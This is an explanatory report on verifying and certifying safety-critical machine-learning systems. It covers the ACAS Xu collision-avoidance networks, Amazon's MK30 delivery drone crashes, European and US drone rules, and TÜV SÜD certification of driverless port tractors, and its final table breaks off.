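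Two properties turned out to be false. One covers the network used when the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for a long time and the previous advisory was "weak left". This network should either repeat "weak left" or advise "clear of conflict". After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network gave a different advisory, which also didn't match the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

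The other false property was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. A tool can check whether a property is true, but people have to decide whether it is the right property to require. In this case the developers accepted the failures, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, which prevents the drone from switching back and forth.

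Verification tools have become much more powerful since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), ranks 13 of them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics processor to calculate upper and lower limits for each neuron's value, layer by layer. It splits neurons into cases only where the limits are too loose to decide whether a property holds. The benchmarks still include the ACAS Xu networks, but they also include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. Some of the questions about that classifier concern changes to a single pixel, so the difference in size exaggerates the progress. A new format for writing properties can cover several networks at once, which would suit a system like ACAS Xu that switches among 45 networks.

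### What the proofs leave out

The head-on property is much weaker than a guarantee that the drone avoids a crash. The two aircraft approach each other at no less than 1,940 feet per second, so they are less than a second apart, and a strong turn moves the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The network's answer comes too late to matter, but the proof is still a useful check on its training because it shows that the network gives a sensible answer in an emergency.

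The proof also assumes that the inputs are correct. If the drone's radar misses the intruder, no property of the network can help. ACAS Xu allows for imprecise sensors by calculating scores for several possible positions of the intruder and averaging them, weighted by how likely each position is. A property that holds for each position can fail for the average. Suppose two positions are equally likely. The scores are 2 for clear, 1 for left and 10 for right in the first, and 2 for clear, 10 for left and 1 for right in the second. "Clear of conflict" is not the best advisory for either position, but it has the lowest average, 2, compared with 5.5 for each turn, so the system would advise the drone to fly straight on. To rule this out, engineers would have to prove a property of the combined calculation.

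Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Verification tools usually treat arithmetic as exact, although both the tool and the network round after every step. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested small image classifiers with a tool meant to prove that no slight change to a given image would alter its label. They adjusted the brightness of each image until the tool could only just prove this, then searched for tiny changes that would alter the label. They tested 64 images on each of five common ways of running the network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a changed image that the network labelled differently, even though the tool had ruled this out.

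Jia and Rinard searched for errors at the edge of what the tool could prove, so an ordinary flight would rarely run into one. The same weakness affects Reluplex, which also rounds, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards do not guarantee correct results. The attack succeeded in half of the cases run with the fastest calculation method and in an eighth of those run with the most reliable. Engineers should therefore verify the network as it will run on the drone's own processor, with limits wide enough to allow for its rounding.

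The competition tightened its rules for the same reason. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated input limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers checked every counterexample against the exact input limits. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a right one.

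### Checking the network and the aircraft together

Whether the drone avoids a collision depends on dozens of advisories in a row and on how the aircraft moves after each. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had proved that the 45 networks prevent collisions over a whole encounter. Bak and Tran tried to prove it. They made generous assumptions: the sensors are perfect, the drone follows each advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. They also checked for collisions only once a second. If a system is unsafe even under these assumptions, the fault is in the system itself rather than in bad data or a slow response.

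Bak and Tran worked backwards from all possible near mid-air collisions, which they divided into about 1.3 million groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to see whether they would have given the advisory that leads from there to the near collision. If so, they went back another second. If this continued until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, out of the system's range, they had found a complete path from normal flight to a near collision. To keep the number of network runs finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and angles to a grid. They then replayed each path on the original networks without rounding to make sure the danger was real.

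The search usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one case, a fast intruder approached the drone from behind. The drone had already left the intruder's path, but the networks turned the drone back into that path.

The encounter in the table above also ends badly. The drone keeps turning right for the next 70 seconds, until it is flying in roughly the same direction as the faster intruder, which catches up with it. When the two aircraft reach the same height, they are 498.5 feet apart, just inside the 500-foot limit. The advisories caused this near collision. The figures in the table show that if the drone had flown straight on, the aircraft would have passed about 4,700 feet apart after 34 seconds, while still separated in height, and would have been more than 10 miles apart by the time they lost that separation.

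Random simulation would probably have missed this case, in which the drone flies at 964 feet per second. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters in which the aircraft started at different heights. Only about seven ended in a near collision, and the drone flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any of them.

They did obtain a proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. But this is at least 680 miles an hour, far faster than a delivery drone flies, and many of the failures involve slow drones and fast intruders. The proof also applies only to a version of the system that rounds its inputs to the grid, so engineers would have to install that version. This may be worthwhile, since rounding reduces accuracy only slightly and the method works for a network of any size.

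*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) splits the proof into two parts. Mathematicians first prove, from the equations of motion, which manoeuvres are safe in each situation for an unlimited time. A verification tool then only has to show that the network always picks one of those manoeuvres, without simulating the flight. The difficult proof about aircraft motion stays valid when engineers retrain the network. Other researchers replace the physics with a second neural network. One benchmark in the 2026 competition tests whether a learned controller keeps a simplified quadcopter stable, using a small network trained to imitate the quadcopter's motion. The reliability of the result therefore depends on how accurately that network imitates the motion.

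### Why camera-based networks are harder

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, each with a clear physical meaning. The large image classifier in the competition has 150,528, one for each colour value of each pixel. Bak and Tran's grid is infeasible with so many inputs, because even with only two settings for each, the number of combinations would have more than 45,000 digits.

The greater obstacle is stating the property to be proved. "The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away" is a simple condition on one input of an ACAS Xu network. For a network that takes camera images, the same condition would require a formula over pixels that picks out all the images showing an aircraft at that distance, in any light and against any background. Engineers have no such formula, and if they did, they would have little need for the network.

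Researchers therefore mostly prove the more modest claim that the network's answer for one particular image stays the same if every pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker. In the competition's benchmark for vision transformers, a common type of image network, the permitted change is one step on a scale of 255. The networks are cut-down versions that label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Such a proof gives some protection against noise and deliberate tampering, but it doesn't cover fog, glare or a dirty lens, and it doesn't show that the original answer was right.

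One way around the problem is to add a model of the camera, as another benchmark in the competition does. It takes a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images and joins it to a second network that generates those images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, so a tool can check it in much the same way as ACAS Xu. But the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, so it wouldn't cover a wet taxiway at sunset if that network never produces one.

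### What aviation authorities ask for

Traditional aviation standards require developers to trace software from its requirements to individual lines of code. Nobody can do this for the roughly 13,000 weights of an ACAS Xu network. ACAS Xu is still an easy case, because the lookup table specifies the right answer for 120 million encounters, while developers of most learned components have only examples.

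EASA addresses this gap in its concept paper of March 2024. Developers must define the operating conditions of the learned component itself and show that their data are accurate and cover those conditions. They must keep the final test data separate from the training data. They must also document how they trained the model, estimate how well it will perform on new data, and verify it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer. This second verification would catch some of the rounding errors that Jia and Rinard exploited. Developers must also provide explanations suited to each user, such as a remote pilot. Where this evidence is insufficient, they must reduce the remaining risk in other ways, such as with a runtime monitor.

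Formal proofs can provide part of this evidence. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, contributed a benchmark to the competition. The benchmark's networks estimate how long an aircraft part will last. The properties to be proved include that small sensor errors barely change the estimate and that the estimate stays within an expected range under given conditions. According to Ladner and colleagues, the company considers such checks crucial for showing that a network has no unintended functions.

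The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is now turning it into rules. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it links to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. A drone that made its own avoidance turns with no one able to intervene would fall under EASA's separate draft guidance on Level 3 systems.

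The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants strict rules on transparency. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes it as calling "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. Taken literally, this might exclude even the ACAS Xu networks, since people can follow every multiplication in them without understanding why the result is "weak right". Proven properties offer a different kind of understanding, of what the network will do but not how it does it.

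Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, has been writing an industry standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that contain machine learning. SAE will publish it as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. Outsiders could comment on a draft until mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. Until authorities recognise a finished standard, manufacturers have to agree with them case by case on what evidence is enough.

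### What drone test sites are for

Every proof about ACAS Xu depends on assumptions that engineers can check only by flying. Bak and Tran assume, for example, that the drone starts each turn immediately. In the encounter above, the aircraft approach each other at about 1,550 feet per second, so a one-second delay brings them closer by about three times the 500-foot limit. Wind, a heavy load or a slow radio link could cause such a delay.

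Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration has designated test sites where developers can fly drones with little risk to others. Crews can stage an encounter by flying a second aircraft safely above the drone and giving the software a false height for it. They can then record how far off the sensors were, and how late and how tightly the drone turned. Engineers flight-tested ACAS Xu in 2014 on Ikhana, a large NASA research drone.

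Test flights cannot show that near collisions are rare enough. By the 3/p rule, engineers would need about 20,000 encounters without a near collision to show that the rate is below the simulated 1.5 per 10,000. At 20 encounters a day, that would take 1,000 days. The flights are more useful for correcting the simulator and the assumptions behind the proofs. If the drone turns at 1.2 degrees per second when the model assumes 1.5, engineers can rerun Bak and Tran's search with the measured value. A company needs separate permission to fly over people's homes, even after good results at a test site.

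## Crashes of Amazon's delivery drones

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has crashed in ways that no proof about a collision-avoidance network would have prevented. In December 2024, two MK30s shut off their motors in midair over a test site in Oregon, and in October 2025, two flew into a crane in Arizona. Others have hit cables beside customers' homes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents, has published records on several of these crashes.

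Amazon's MK30 drone has six propellers. It takes off vertically, cruises like a plane at about 67 mph, and drops its package from a height of about 13 feet. It can carry five pounds to a customer up to 7.5 miles away, and it takes off, flies and lands without anyone steering it.

### How two drones switched off their motors in mid-air

On the morning of December 16, 2024, an MK30 drone dropped a package at a dummy house on Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, and flew back to its landing pad. It was still 217 feet up when it cut the power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, a second drone cut its power at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, traces both crashes to the lidar that measured the drones' height.

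That morning the lidar gave false readings, and the software wrongly determined that the drone had landed. It then cut power to the propellers, as it should after a landing, because spinning propellers can injure anyone who comes near. Like the software in the Cruise car that pulled over after its crash, it applied a sensible rule in the wrong situation. A drone falls 217 feet in less than four seconds, which is too little time for a remote operator to understand the fault and restart the motors.

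The NTSB found that the probable cause was "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", as quoted in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Sources disagree about whether rain contributed. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying through light rain and that the update had made the lidar more easily confused by it. But according to FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. If so, the fault was worse than Bloomberg's account suggests, because the drones could misjudge their height by 200 feet in dry air.

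Amazon paused its drone deliveries in January 2025 but said the crashes were not the "primary reason". It cited dust around its Phoenix site, which in rare cases could also cause false altitude readings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved changes to the altitude sensing on March 12, and deliveries resumed in April.

Other companies' aircraft have crashed after similar errors. In 2019, strong vibration triggered the ground-sensing system of an experimental Aurora aircraft during an automatic landing. The NTSB found that the autopilot switched to "ground" mode and slowed the rotors, which made the aircraft lose lift. In March 2025, a software error switched a Pyka drone into the mode for abandoning a take-off, according to RecallCheck's *PYKA INC PELICAN*. The drone reduced power too early and landed hard. In both cases, the software switched to a mode meant for the ground or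 the runway while the aircraft was in the air.

### Why two different sensors are better than two alike

The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had two squat switches, metal prongs underneath that pushed in when the drone touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's sources said the MK27 confirmed a landing only when two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30.

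Some invented numbers illustrate what such a switch adds. Suppose a lidar falsely signals a landing on one flight in 1,000. Nine in ten of these errors have a cause that would affect any lidar on the drone, such as dust or a bad software update, and the rest come from random faults in that one unit.

If engineers add a second lidar and cut the motors only when both signal a landing, dust or a bad update still causes false signals in both, so the drone falls on about nine flights in 10,000 instead of ten. Suppose they add a switch instead. It gives a false signal as often as a lidar, once in 1,000 flights, but for unrelated reasons such as mud. The switch and the lidar are then both wrong on only one flight in a million, which makes the drone about 900 times less likely to fall than with two lidars.

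The gain disappears if a single cause can disable both sensors. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the sensors' separate error rates and $c$ for the rate of the shared cause, the probability of a false landing signal is

$$P = c + (1-c)\,p_1p_2$$

Suppose the software that combines the two signals has a fault that makes it register a landing once in 10,000 flights, whatever the sensors detect. Then $P$ is about 1.01 in 10,000, roughly 100 times the rate without that fault. More accurate sensors would hardly reduce $P$, because almost all of the risk comes from $c$.

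Requiring two sensors to agree makes the drone more likely to miss a real landing and leave its propellers spinning. If each sensor misses one landing in 1,000, the drone will miss about two in 1,000. A two-out-of-three vote reduces both missed and false landings to about three in a million, provided all three sensors fail independently. The MK27's two switches were alike, so if mud had jammed both, their wrong readings could have overridden a correct one from the lidar.

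In Oregon, nothing would have pressed the switches at 217 feet, so their readings would have overridden the lidar's. Three people familiar with the programme told Bloomberg that a backup sensor might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident. She also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer than its predecessors, and that regulators had validated the design.

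On the known facts, the two-out-of-three vote would have stopped this failure, unless the update had also broken the vote. Amazon is right, though, that one missing part doesn't make the whole drone less safe than the older model. The replacement could be a barometer instead of a switch. A barometer is too imprecise to detect a touchdown, but it can easily distinguish 200 feet from zero, so it could block the motor cut-off at that height. Amazon says it now combines several sensor inputs so that a wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident. Kudrna declined to explain how, so outsiders can't check whether those inputs share a weakness.

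### The crane in Arizona

On October 1, 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, near Phoenix, nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt, but a battery fire broke out. *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA* (2025) reproduces the NTSB's account of both collisions:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 | The crane arrives at a building site |
| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
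| 7:30–8:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 9:49 | The first drone hits it |
| 9:56 | The second drone leaves Amazon's site |
| 9:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

Amazon's crews scanned the area twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so a crane that went up just after the morning scan could stand unnoticed for about five hours. The drones' planned height was about 200 feet and the top of the crane about 197 feet, so even a drone exactly on its route would have had almost no clearance.

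The second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first stopped sending data. If Amazon had halted launches on that route as soon as the first drone disappeared, the second collision would not have happened. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a "systemic problem". That seems fair, since both drones flew the same kind of route, at the same height, after the same scan.

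The NTSB has not explained why the drones failed to avoid the crane. Its record of the first collision, listed as a factual report (NTSB Reports, 2025), gives no probable cause and does not resolve a conflict about height. The crane operator estimated that the drones struck at 150 to 165 feet, but the first drone's last recorded height was about 200 feet. Amazon finished its own review much faster. *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that the company paused its Arizona deliveries the day after the crashes and planned to resume them a day later.

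Maps don't show temporary obstacles, so the drone has to detect them in flight, and thin ones are hard to detect early enough. At 67 mph, or 30 metres per second, a drone that takes a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 120 metres to stop. If its camera has 4,000 pixels across a 90-degree view, a steel tube 10 centimetres thick covers about two pixels at that distance, and a cable one centimetre thick covers a fifth of one. A lidar with beams a tenth of a degree apart leaves gaps of 21 centimetres at 120 metres, so its pulses can pass on either side of the cable.

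Two side-by-side cameras can estimate distance by matching the same point in both images. This often fails for a horizontal cable, because every point along it looks the same. The upper part of the Arizona crane was a lattice, which is mostly open air, but it was still much easier to see than a cable.

### Cables near customers' homes

On November 18, 2025, an MK30 drone clipped an internet cable while taking off from a customer's backyard in Waco, Texas. It then made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", in which the drone switches to vertical flight, scans for a clear spot and lands there. The FAA opened an inquiry, but the NTSB decided the incident did not meet its threshold for an investigation.

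A similar collision a year later ended worse. On November 20, 2026, an MK30 delivered a bottle of shampoo in Huntington Woods, near Detroit, then hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away and lost a propeller. It crashed onto a neighbour's garage and became tangled in power lines, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (Kimmins, 2026) reports that the customer, Jim Brennan, had noticed beforehand that the drone was under a wire and would hit it on the way up. The FAA is investigating.

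The MK30 had reached the delivery point without touching the cable. If it came straight down, going straight back up might have been safe, although wind can push a hovering drone a few feet sideways. If it drifted under the cable, it needed a sensor that could detect wires above it.

Amazon says that nobody was hurt and that such incidents are extremely rare among nearly 6,000 deliveries a day. At that volume, an accident that damages a roof or injures someone once in a million deliveries would happen about every 167 days. Amazon's goal is 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030, and the same rate would then cause 500 accidents a year, or more than one a day.

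### Which failures involved machine learning

The OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the Oregon crashes to an "AI malfunction". That summary is AI-generated, and the NTSB's finding of probable cause doesn't support it. Comparing a height with a threshold and counting sensor votes are ordinary programming. Amazon hasn't published the MK30's software design, so the classification below is partly inference.

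| Accident | What failed | Learned or conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 2024 | Height reading and landing detection | Probably conventional software |
| Arizona, 2025 | Rooftop scans and the decision to keep launching | People and procedures |
| Arizona, 2025 | Obstacle detection on board, if it was active | Probably learned, at least in part |
| Texas, 2025, and Michigan, 2026 | Avoiding a cable during the climb | Probably learned, at least in part |

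Official accident categories don't show whether a learned component caused a crash either. In February 2025 another MK30 at the Oregon site rose unexpectedly after landing, began to oscillate and hit the ground. The NTSB (2025) found that the drone had failed to keep clear of an obstacle and filed the accident under "Aircraft control - Pilot", although the MK30 flies itself. To count crashes caused by learned components, a researcher would have to read each file, and many files would not contain the necessary information.

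If the Oregon fault was conventional, Amazon could have found it with long-established methods. Engineers performing a hazard analysis would ask what happens if the lidar wrongly reads zero height. They could feed that reading into a simulated drone at 200 feet and see the motors stop. They could also try to prove that the software never cuts the motors while a second height sensor reads more than ten feet. This would be much easier than proving something about a neural network, because the rule involves only a few numbers and conditions.

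Rules for learned components, such as EASA's guidance, would not have covered this fault. A safety case for an AI product therefore has to include the ordinary code around the neural network, the people who scan for cranes and the rule for halting launches. Cable detection does require the methods for learned components, along with test flights near real wires.

### How American operators get permission to fly out of sight

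American rules for small drones normally require the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight. A delivery company cannot do this, so it needs special permission to fly "beyond visual line of sight". Amazon's Arizona flights operated under Part 135, the rules for small commercial air carriers, with an FAA exemption from requirements that don't suit a drone. The FAA also sets detailed conditions, called operations specifications, for each operator. Changing them can require another environmental review, as in the FAA's *Amazon Prime Air Amendment to Operations Specifications (OpSpecs)* (2025), which covers the Oregon site.

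The FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, in August 2025. It would replace most individual exemptions with two standard routes: permits for smaller, lower-risk operations, and certificates with closer oversight for larger ones. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet accepted industry standards instead of going through full aircraft certification. Drones would generally fly below 400 feet, with stricter conditions over more densely populated areas.

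Part 108 is not yet in force, so operators still depend on individual permissions. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the FAA submitted the final text for federal review in the summer of 2026 and that it was still under review on December 8, after Congress's deadline. The final version may differ from the proposal. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects the rule to make long-distance flights routine for deliveries, emergency response and infrastructure inspection. AOPA cited the Arizona collisions as a reason for caution.

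### One delivery under the European method

European operators usually apply to a national authority with a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) when a flight is too risky for the basic drone rules but does not need full aircraft certification. JARUS, a group of aviation authorities, developed the method. SORA scores the danger to people on the ground and the danger to other aircraft separately, then combines the scores into a level from I to VI that determines how much evidence the operator must provide.

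Take an invented drone that weighs 20 kilograms, measures two metres across and cruises at 30 metres per second. It will carry a package at a height of 60 metres over a suburb with 4,000 people per square kilometre, far from any airport and outside controlled airspace. Under version 2.5 of the method, the assessment goes as follows:

| Step | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Initial ground risk | The drone's size and speed, over fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre | 6 |
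| Credit for shelter | Most people are indoors | 5 |
| Credit for a parachute | A slower impact is less likely to kill | 4 |
| Air risk | Low flight over a built-up area, outside controlled airspace | Class c, on a scale from a to d |
| Combined level | Ground risk 4 with air risk c | IV |

The ground score is roughly logarithmic. Over farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, a hundredth of the limit used here, the initial score would be 4 instead of 6. The operator must also provide evidence for each credit, such as test results for the parachute.

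In this example, the parachute doesn't reduce the combined level, because air risk class c requires at least level IV however safe the people below are. To reach level III, the operator would also have to show, for instance with local traffic data, that other aircraft are rare enough on this route to qualify for class b. Even then, the drone would need some way to avoid the remaining aircraft.

Each level has a target for how often the operator may lose control of the drone: about once in 1,000 flight hours at level III and once in 10,000 at level IV. By the 3/p rule, an operator relying on flights alone would need 3,000 hours without a loss of control to show that it meets the level III target, or 30,000 hours for level IV. A fleet making 6,000 ten-minute flights a day would complete 30,000 hours in a month, but a new company with five drones would need years. Operators can therefore also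 use design evidence and other tests.

Neither risk score includes cranes or cables. The method covers them by requiring procedures such as surveying the route before a flight. Amazon's rooftop scans were one such procedure, so an authority assessing a delivery service should ask how quickly the operator would learn of a crane that went up after the morning survey.

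## Certifying AI as the safety function of a driverless port tractor

A terminal tractor is a short, heavy truck that tows trailers around ports and freight yards, often close to people on foot. Driverless machines usually rely on a conventional device, such as the laser scanner on the warehouse cart, to stop for people. In December 2026 Oxa, an Oxford company that develops self-driving software for industrial vehicles, announced a tractor that uses AI for this instead. TÜV SÜD, a German testing body, had certified it.

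### What TÜV SÜD assessed

TÜV SÜD certified the tractor as "autonomous mobile machinery" under the EU's new Machinery Regulation, according to Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026). Browning (2026), in *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety*, reports that the assessment covered perception, collision avoidance and cybersecurity. TÜV SÜD says this is the first machine it has certified in which AI performs safety functions. Oxa's chief executive, Paul Newman, goes further, calling the certification "a world-first for Physical AI".

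Neither account gives the tractor's top speed, its maximum load or the weather it can work in. They mention kinds of site (ports, distribution centres and industrial yards) but no approved location in Europe. They also don't report how often the AI may miss a person, or whether a conventional device backs it up.

The certificate applies to one vehicle configuration. Oxa also offers its system, NexSys, as a retrofit for existing vehicles, but another tractor would need its own assessment because its brakes may be weaker or its cameras may have a different view. According to Business Quarter, the companies that use the tractors remain responsible for assessing the risks at each site. The first certified tractors are headed for working ports in Dubai, where EU law does not apply.

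### How engineers make an ordinary machine safe

Machine safety starts with a hazard analysis. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the manufacturer defines how people will use the machine, including foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer then lists the hazards and estimates how likely and how severe each injury would be.

The manufacturer must reduce the risks in a fixed order. It removes hazards through the design where it can, then adds protective measures against those that remain, and only then warns users about any remaining risks. For a tractor, this could mean limiting its speed, then adding a function that stops it when people are in its way, and finally telling workers to wear bright vests.

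A stop function needs a sensor, a computer or relay that triggers the stop, and a brake. The tractor should still stop if one of these parts fails. An emergency stop button does not replace this function, because the Regulation allows such buttons only as a backup.

Engineers then decide how reliable the stop function has to be. The usual standard, ISO 13849, has five performance levels, each with a limit on how often the function may fail dangerously:

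| Performance level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than |
|---|---|
| a | One in 10,000 hours |
| b | One in 100,000 hours |
| c | One in about 330,000 hours |
| d | One in 1 million hours |
| e | One in 10 million hours |

The required level depends on how badly the machine could hurt someone, how often people are near it, and whether they could get out of the way. A tractor can kill and may be near people all day, so it needs level d if they can usually get out of the way and level e if they can't.

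Engineers calculate the level from the failure rates of the parts, whether a second part can take over, and how quickly the system notices a fault. The standard also has rules for developing the software. But the failure rates only count broken parts, so they leave out cases where a working camera and computer miss a worker crouching in a dark raincoat.

The gap matters less for a laser scanner, which only has to detect that something reflects its light. Testers can check it with a dark object of a set size, but no single test object can represent all the people a neural network has to recognise.

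Several newer standards address this problem. ISO 21448, written for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera blinded by low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. For machinery, IEC TS 62998 covers sensors that protect people, including how well they detect under different conditions. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions across industries, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. ISO and IEC started work on a follow-up, TS 22440, to set requirements. Neither account of Oxa's certification names the standards TÜV SÜD applied to the AI.

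### How far ahead the tractor must detect a person

Suppose a tractor is moving at 5 metres per second, or about 11 miles an hour. It takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The formula used for the warehouse cart gives its stopping distance:

$$d = 5 \times 0.3 + \frac{5^2}{2 \times 3} \approx 5.7 \text{ metres}$$

If the software waits for three more camera frames at 10 frames per second before it brakes, the tractor travels another 1.5 metres and needs about 7.2 metres in total to stop. Engineers may still want it to wait, because if the network wrongly detects a person in one frame out of 1,000, a tractor that brakes on a single frame will stop unnecessarily about every 100 seconds.

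The person may also be walking towards the tractor. Machine-safety engineers commonly assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. The tractor takes about two seconds to stop, and in that time the person covers about 3.1 metres. The network therefore has to detect the person from 8.8 metres away, or from 10.8 metres if it waits for the extra frames.

At 10 metres per second, the distance grows from 8.8 metres to about 25. A network that reliably detects people at 15 metres would be good enough for the slower tractor but not for the faster one. Oxa's certification is therefore hard for outsiders to interpret without the speed limit.

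### Why testing cannot show that misses are rare enough

Suppose the tractor meets a person 60 times an hour, and its stop function has to meet the limit for level d, one dangerous failure in a million hours. If every missed person counts as a dangerous failure, the probability $p$ of a miss in one encounter must satisfy

$$p < \frac{1}{60 \times 1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about 1.7 in 100 million. By the 3/p rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take 180 million encounters without a miss. That is 3 million hours, or more than 340 years for one tractor working around the clock. A hundred tractors would need almost three and a half years, and the manufacturer would probably have changed the software by then. Somebody would also have to look for the misses, since the tractor cannot report a person it has not detected.

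Testing single camera frames is quick, but it can't show how often the network will miss a person in several frames in a row, because those misses aren't independent. Suppose the network misses a person in 1% of frames, which testers could confirm in an afternoon, and the tractor fails only if it misses the same person in four frames in a row. If the misses were independent, this would happen once in 100 million encounters, which would be good enough.

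But four frames taken within half a second are almost identical. If the network does not recognise a crouching worker in the first, it will probably miss the worker in the other three. If one encounter in 100,000 involves someone the network cannot recognise at all, the miss rate is 600 times the limit, however well the network performs on the average frame.

The calculation is strict, because most people would step out of the way of a tractor that failed to detect them. If only one detection failure in 100 led to an injury, and the target were one injury in a million hours, 1.8 million encounters would be enough. A hundred tractors could complete those in less than two weeks. But the manufacturer would need evidence that people step aside 99 times out of 100, including when they have their backs turned or are wearing ear protection.

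A second detector helps more. Suppose a conventional scanner misses one person in 1,000, for reasons unrelated to the network's mistakes. The network could then be allowed to miss up to 1.7 people in 100,000, a rate that could be demonstrated with one tractor in about 125 days. Heavy spray could blind both detectors at once, so the real benefit would be smaller. Even so, a tractor with a separate conventional stop is much easier to certify than one that depends on AI alone.

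### What stops the Fernride and Embotech tractors

Two other companies had already announced TÜV SÜD certifications for driverless terminal tractors. The first was Fernride, from Munich. FERNRIDE (2024) reported that TÜV SÜD had reviewed its hazard analysis and the specifications and test plan for its safety functions. In July 2025 FERNRIDE (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had certified its "safety concept and system design" and that the Estonian Transport Administration had also given its approval. It added that a container terminal near Tallinn was moving to driverless operation with three tractors.

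TÜV SÜD described the same assessment more modestly, as "a key intermediate step" towards CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law. It said that the first driverless test runs under real conditions were still in preparation. Assessing a concept can show that a tractor would be safe if built as planned, but the company still has to show that the finished tractor matches the plan.

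Fernride's chief executive, Hendrik Kramer, said in Tech.eu's *FERNRIDE becomes first in Europe to earn TÜV SÜD certification* that the company listed about 5,000 risks and built ten safety functions to deal with them. One is a "hazard zone monitor", which slows the tractor when something is in front of it or approaching. Like the cart's scanner, such a monitor could work without machine learning, but Kramer did not explain how it detects objects, so it is unknown whether Fernride's safety stop depends on AI.

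Kramer also said that Fernride had tested the system extensively, in the field and at test sites, "to statistically prove the system's reliability". Such tests can reveal common faults and check braking distances, but they can't show a failure rate as low as level d requires. To show that, the three tractors in Estonia would have to run for 114 years without a dangerous failure.

Embotech, a Swiss company, has published more about its design. In 2026 EVMagz reported that TÜV SÜD had issued a type-examination certificate for Embotech's tractor system, which allows driverless use on gated industrial sites. In a type examination, the testing body assesses a product's design and usually a specimen, so it goes further than the review of Fernride's concept.

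Alexander Domahidi of Embotech told EVMagz that an "AI stack" drives the tractor, while a separate "deterministic safety path" safeguards the AI. Because he contrasts the safety path with the AI, Embotech's safety stop appears to be conventional, probably with no learned component. The word "deterministic" alone doesn't prove this, since most trained neural networks also always give the same output for the same input.

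Embotech's tractors work at APM Terminals Maasvlakte II in Rotterdam. Royal Terberg Group's *APM Terminals Maasvlakte II, Embotech and Terberg expand Automated Terminal Tractor fleet* reports that the first five passed their site tests in November 2025. The tests were run under controlled conditions and included narrow lanes, reverse parking and other traffic. Mixed traffic is difficult for a simple safety path, because one that brakes for every nearby object may stop the tractor whenever another truck passes.

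| | Fernride | Embotech | Oxa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 |
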